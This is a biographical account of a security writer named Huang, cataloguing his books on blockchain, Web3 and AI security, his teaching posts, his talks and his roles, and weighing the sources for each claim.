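The 2018 book from China Machine Press was in Chinese. A note at the bookseller Angus & Robertson gives its English title as *Blockchain Security Technical Guide* and names Huang as the author. A web search did not find the publisher's page, so it is unclear whether he had co-authors.

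Huang wrote his first book in English, *Blockchain and Web3*, with Winston Ma, an investor and lawyer who used to work for the state investment fund China Investment Corporation. Huang's biographies date it to 2023, but Wiley's copyright page gives 2022. The book introduces business readers to the "metaverse", a hoped-for internet of shared virtual worlds, and to the digital currencies, games and tokens that might support it. Two of the ten chapters cover privacy and security, Huang's field.

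In one of the book's forewords, Yale Li, the chairman of CSA GCR, praises Huang's "research leadership as VP of Research at CSA GCR". The organisation's 2021 handbook doesn't mention that title, but its chairman evidently recognised it by 2022. The foreword doesn't show when Huang received the title. Li was a colleague who later edited a book with Huang, so he isn't neutral, but he would have known who held a senior title in his own organisation. He also mentions the "60 Blockchain Leaders" award of 2021.

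Two Springer books on Web3 security followed. Huang edited *A Comprehensive Guide for Web3 Security* (2023) with Dyma Budorin, Lisa Tan, Ma and Zhijun William Zhang, who appears to be the World Bank specialist from Huang's blockchain working group. Editors of such books plan them and recruit contributors, who write many of the chapters. Huang wrote one chapter alone, *Chain Security* (2023), on the computers, algorithms and networks that keep a blockchain running. *Smart Contract Security* (Parisi and Budorin, 2023) covers the programs that run on the blockchain.

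Carlo Parisi replaced Budorin as an editor of the second volume, *Web3 Applications Security and New Security Landscape* (2024). It extends the subject to ransomware, attacks through third-party software, AI security and the threat from quantum computers. According to the bookseller Ex Libris, it also includes advice for individual users.

*Web3* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a Cambridge University Press textbook for MBA students and professionals. It begins with how blockchains reach agreement and handle more traffic, then covers digital currencies, decentralised finance and regulation. Each chapter ends with questions for students. Huang's four co-authors include academics at Yale, New York University and Harvard Business School. The title page credits all five jointly, without showing who wrote which chapter.

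*Beginning with Web3* (Huang, 2024), from the Indian publisher BPB, is a book for programmers. Huang is its only author, but most of the book lists in his biographies leave it out. It starts with the Ethereum blockchain and how to keep cryptographic keys safe, then covers building applications for finance and digital collectibles. The last chapter is about using ChatGPT in that work.

### The turn to AI

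In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Huang began work on a book about the security of generative AI, according to *Book Introduction*, his post on the CSA's blog (Huang, 2024). The book may explain why he dates his OWASP work on language models from that month, before the OWASP project existed.

Huang and four academics had earlier edited *Beyond AI*, which Springer published in December 2023, within two days of the first Web3 security guide. The book looks at how businesses in finance, property, gaming and other fields might combine ChatGPT with Web3, his earlier subject. NYU Stern, the business school of one of the editors, also describes it as an edited book.

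*Generative AI Security* followed in April 2024. Huang edited it with five others, including Yale Li and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It had 19 further co-authors and 14 reviewers, some of whom wrote forewords. The editors kept revising the text because the technology was changing so quickly, and stopped adding new developments on 28 November 2023.

The book first explains how generative AI works, then how to secure it, and finally how to use it for security work. The chapter on models covers attacks such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training, and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training data. Another chapter applies the CSA's existing cloud safeguards to generative AI and discusses what new ones it might need, a task Huang's controls group at the CSA later took up. Several contributors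 to the book, including Nick Hamilton, Sean Wright and Vishwas Manral, also worked with him there.

Huang was still publishing Web3 books in 2024, but all three of his 2025 titles are about AI. The first, *LLM Design Patterns*, is a 538-page manual for engineers that covers much more than security. It describes reusable solutions to common problems in building language models, from cleaning the training data to testing the finished model (Huang, 2025). One pattern is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Packt, the publisher, names Huang as the only author.

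The second, *Agentic AI*, is about what AI agents are and how businesses use them, with chapters on banking, insurance, healthcare and robotics. Three other chapters deal with security, including one on using agents to attack systems and one on using them for defence. Huang's biographies date the book to July 2025, while the bookseller Buchhandlung Schwartz lists the hardback for 10 June. Huang is the sole editor, and he also wrote three of the twelve chapters alone and co-wrote the other nine, according to the chapter list on EconPapers, an economics bibliography.

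Huang and Chris Hughes wrote *Securing AI Agents* (Huang and Hughes, 2025), which came out on 2 October 2025. Hughes runs Aquia, a cybersecurity consultancy, and had already co-written three chapters of *Agentic AI*. The new book covers how to anticipate attacks on agents, how agents can prove their identity to one another, and how to test them. According to the publisher's description at the bookseller Schweitzer, it also presents security methods from the CSA and OWASP, where Huang leads projects, and case studies of start-ups that sell protection for agents.

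No new book of his from 2026 turned up. The 2026 *Agentic AI* listed by Akademibokhandeln is the paperback edition. As technical reviewer, he checked the manuscript of Farlow's *Practical AI Security* for errors. No Starch Press published that book in June 2026.

### What "eight books" means

The biography in *Beginning with Web3* describes Huang as "author and chief editor of 8 books". Outside publishers had released eight of his books by the end of 2024, including that one, so the figure is probably accurate if it excludes his company's books.

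| Published | Book | Publisher | Huang's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Blockchain Security Technical Guide* | China Machine Press | Author; co-authors unclear |
| 2022 | *Blockchain and Web3* | Wiley | One of two authors |
| December 2023 | *Beyond AI* | Springer | One of five editors |
| December 2023 | *A Comprehensive Guide for Web3 Security* | Springer | One of five editors |
| April 2024 | *Generative AI Security* | Springer | One of six editors |
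| June 2024 | *Web3 Applications Security and New Security Landscape* | Springer | One of five editors |
| 2024 | *Web3* | Cambridge University Press | One of five authors |
| 2024 | *Beginning with Web3* | BPB | Sole author |
| May 2025 | *LLM Design Patterns* | Packt | Sole author |
| June 2025 | *Agentic AI* | Springer | Sole editor; wrote or co-wrote every chapter |
| October 2025 | *Securing AI Agents* | Springer | One of two authors |

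He edited four of the first eight books with others and co-wrote at least two more. The CSA's award announcement described him as "author of eight books", which suggests he wrote them all. His Stackforce profile more accurately lists him as a "Book Editor" for Springer. It also lists him as "Chief Editor" of three of the Springer books, but Springer names him first among the editors without using that title.

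Huang's books from DistributedApps.ai are best counted separately because no outside publisher chose or edited them. They are *The Handbook for Chief AI Officers* and the two volumes of *Practical Guide for AI Engineers*, all from 2024. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, names the company as their publisher in its profile of him. His biography at AI Cloud Governance also lists *AI Ascension: A Story of Fiction and Reality*, without naming a publisher.

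### Teaching and shorter writing

Huang teaches Generative AI for Data Security, a graduate course, as an adjunct professor at the University of San Francisco. Universities generally hire adjuncts to teach particular courses, not for permanent research posts. The university's website lists him, which is good evidence that he holds the job, and Stackforce gives April 2025 as his start date. The faculty page doesn't include a syllabus or show how many times he has taught the course.

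He has taught longer at EC-Council, a company that sells cybersecurity courses and certificates. According to his profile, he started there in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, so his first course may well have been on blockchain or general security. He teaches generative AI and agentic AI security, according to his biography in Farlow's book, but it doesn't distinguish his EC-Council courses from his university course.

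Huang publishes much of his shorter writing in his newsletter and on the CSA's blog. He also contributes to SC Media, a news outlet, and is a guest contributor to the research site of Snyk, which sells security software and uses the site partly to reach customers. He has a shop on Payhip, a platform for selling digital products, where his *About Me* repeats his usual biography.

### Talks since 2018

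Organisers' pages confirm only his recent appearances. His biography on BPB Online lists earlier keynote speeches at Consensus 2018, a blockchain conference in New York, and at two 2019 events connected with the professional bodies ACM and IEEE. These fit the work he was doing then, but the conference programmes would be needed to confirm that he spoke and that the speeches were keynotes.

The list also includes "The Davos World Economic Forum 2020 Blockchain Conference", which later biographies shorten to "Davos WEF". Companies and industry groups hold many events of their own in Davos during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting each January, and the longer name sounds more like one of those than a session at the Forum itself. Unless the Forum's programme lists the conference, "spoke in Davos" is a safer description than "spoke at the World Economic Forum".

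In September 2023 he moderated a workshop at the CSA's AI Think Tank Day, where Jason Clinton, head of security at the AI company Anthropic, discussed protecting the most advanced models. Huang describes the workshop in his post on the CSA's blog. He also gave a keynote at the CSA's AI summit that year, according to his biography in the Cambridge textbook.

Terrapinn, the organiser of Identity Week America 2025, scheduled Huang to speak on the first day about deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people's faces or voices. His session was to cover scams in which criminals impersonate a company's finance chief, and how staff and software can spot the fakes. Terrapinn last updated the page listing the talk in July 2025, so it shows only what he was due to present.

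His biographies also mention RSA, a major security conference. His one dated appearance there is a podcast with Hughes, *A CISO's Field Guide to Securing AI Agents*, in which they discussed their new book. (A CISO is a company's head of information security.) The conference's organiser, RSAC, published the podcast on 1 December 2025. ISC2 also has a speaker page for Huang, but it lists no session or date.

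### His posts in late 2026

Huang's main paid work is probably still DistributedApps.ai, though none of these sources describes his income. The biography in Farlow's book, which No Starch Press had just printed, is good evidence that he was still running the company in June 2026. The university's page was online in August and lists much the same posts, but its text could be a year older, apart from the teaching job.

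Huang's own profile lists him as a strategic adviser to the company WhitegloveAI since October 2024 and as a founding member of AI Circle, a careers network for people in AI, since September 2024. The profile dates from about May 2026, judging by the lengths of service it gives. The Org also lists both roles but closely follows the profile, so both depend on his own account. Neither page describes his work for WhitegloveAI or states whether the company pays him.

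The third is the OpenAI Forum, a community that OpenAI runs, which he joined in July 2024. The ISC2 page describes its purpose as discussion of AI's development and effects among experts and students. The profile lists the Forum under "OpenAI" in his work experience, where it could be mistaken for a job, but membership does not make him an employee or an official adviser.

Huang's post at the World Digital Technology Academy is more substantial. Stackforce lists its start date as November 2023. According to the ISC2 page, he led the academy's standard for testing the security of generative AI applications. Li, his former chairman at CSA GCR, is the academy's deputy chairman, which may explain how Huang came to work there.

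| Post | Kind of work | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and chief AI officer, DistributedApps.ai | His own business | June 2026 |
| Adjunct professor, University of San Francisco | Teaching | August 2026 |
| Instructor, EC-Council | Teaching | June 2026 |
| Co-chair, CSA AI Safety Working Group | Volunteer | November 2026 |
| Co-chair, CSA AI Controls Framework group | Volunteer | April 2026 |
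| Lead, OWASP AIVSS | Volunteer | June 2026 |
| Lead, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 | Volunteer | July 2026 |
| Co-chair, AI STR group, World Digital Technology Academy | Working group; pay not stated | June 2026 |
| Vice-president of research, CSA GCR | Pay not stated | About May 2026, own profile |
| Strategic adviser, WhitegloveAI | Advisory; pay not stated | About May 2026, own profile |
| Founding member, AI Circle | Membership | About May 2026, own profile |
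| Member, OpenAI Forum | Membership | About May 2026, own profile |
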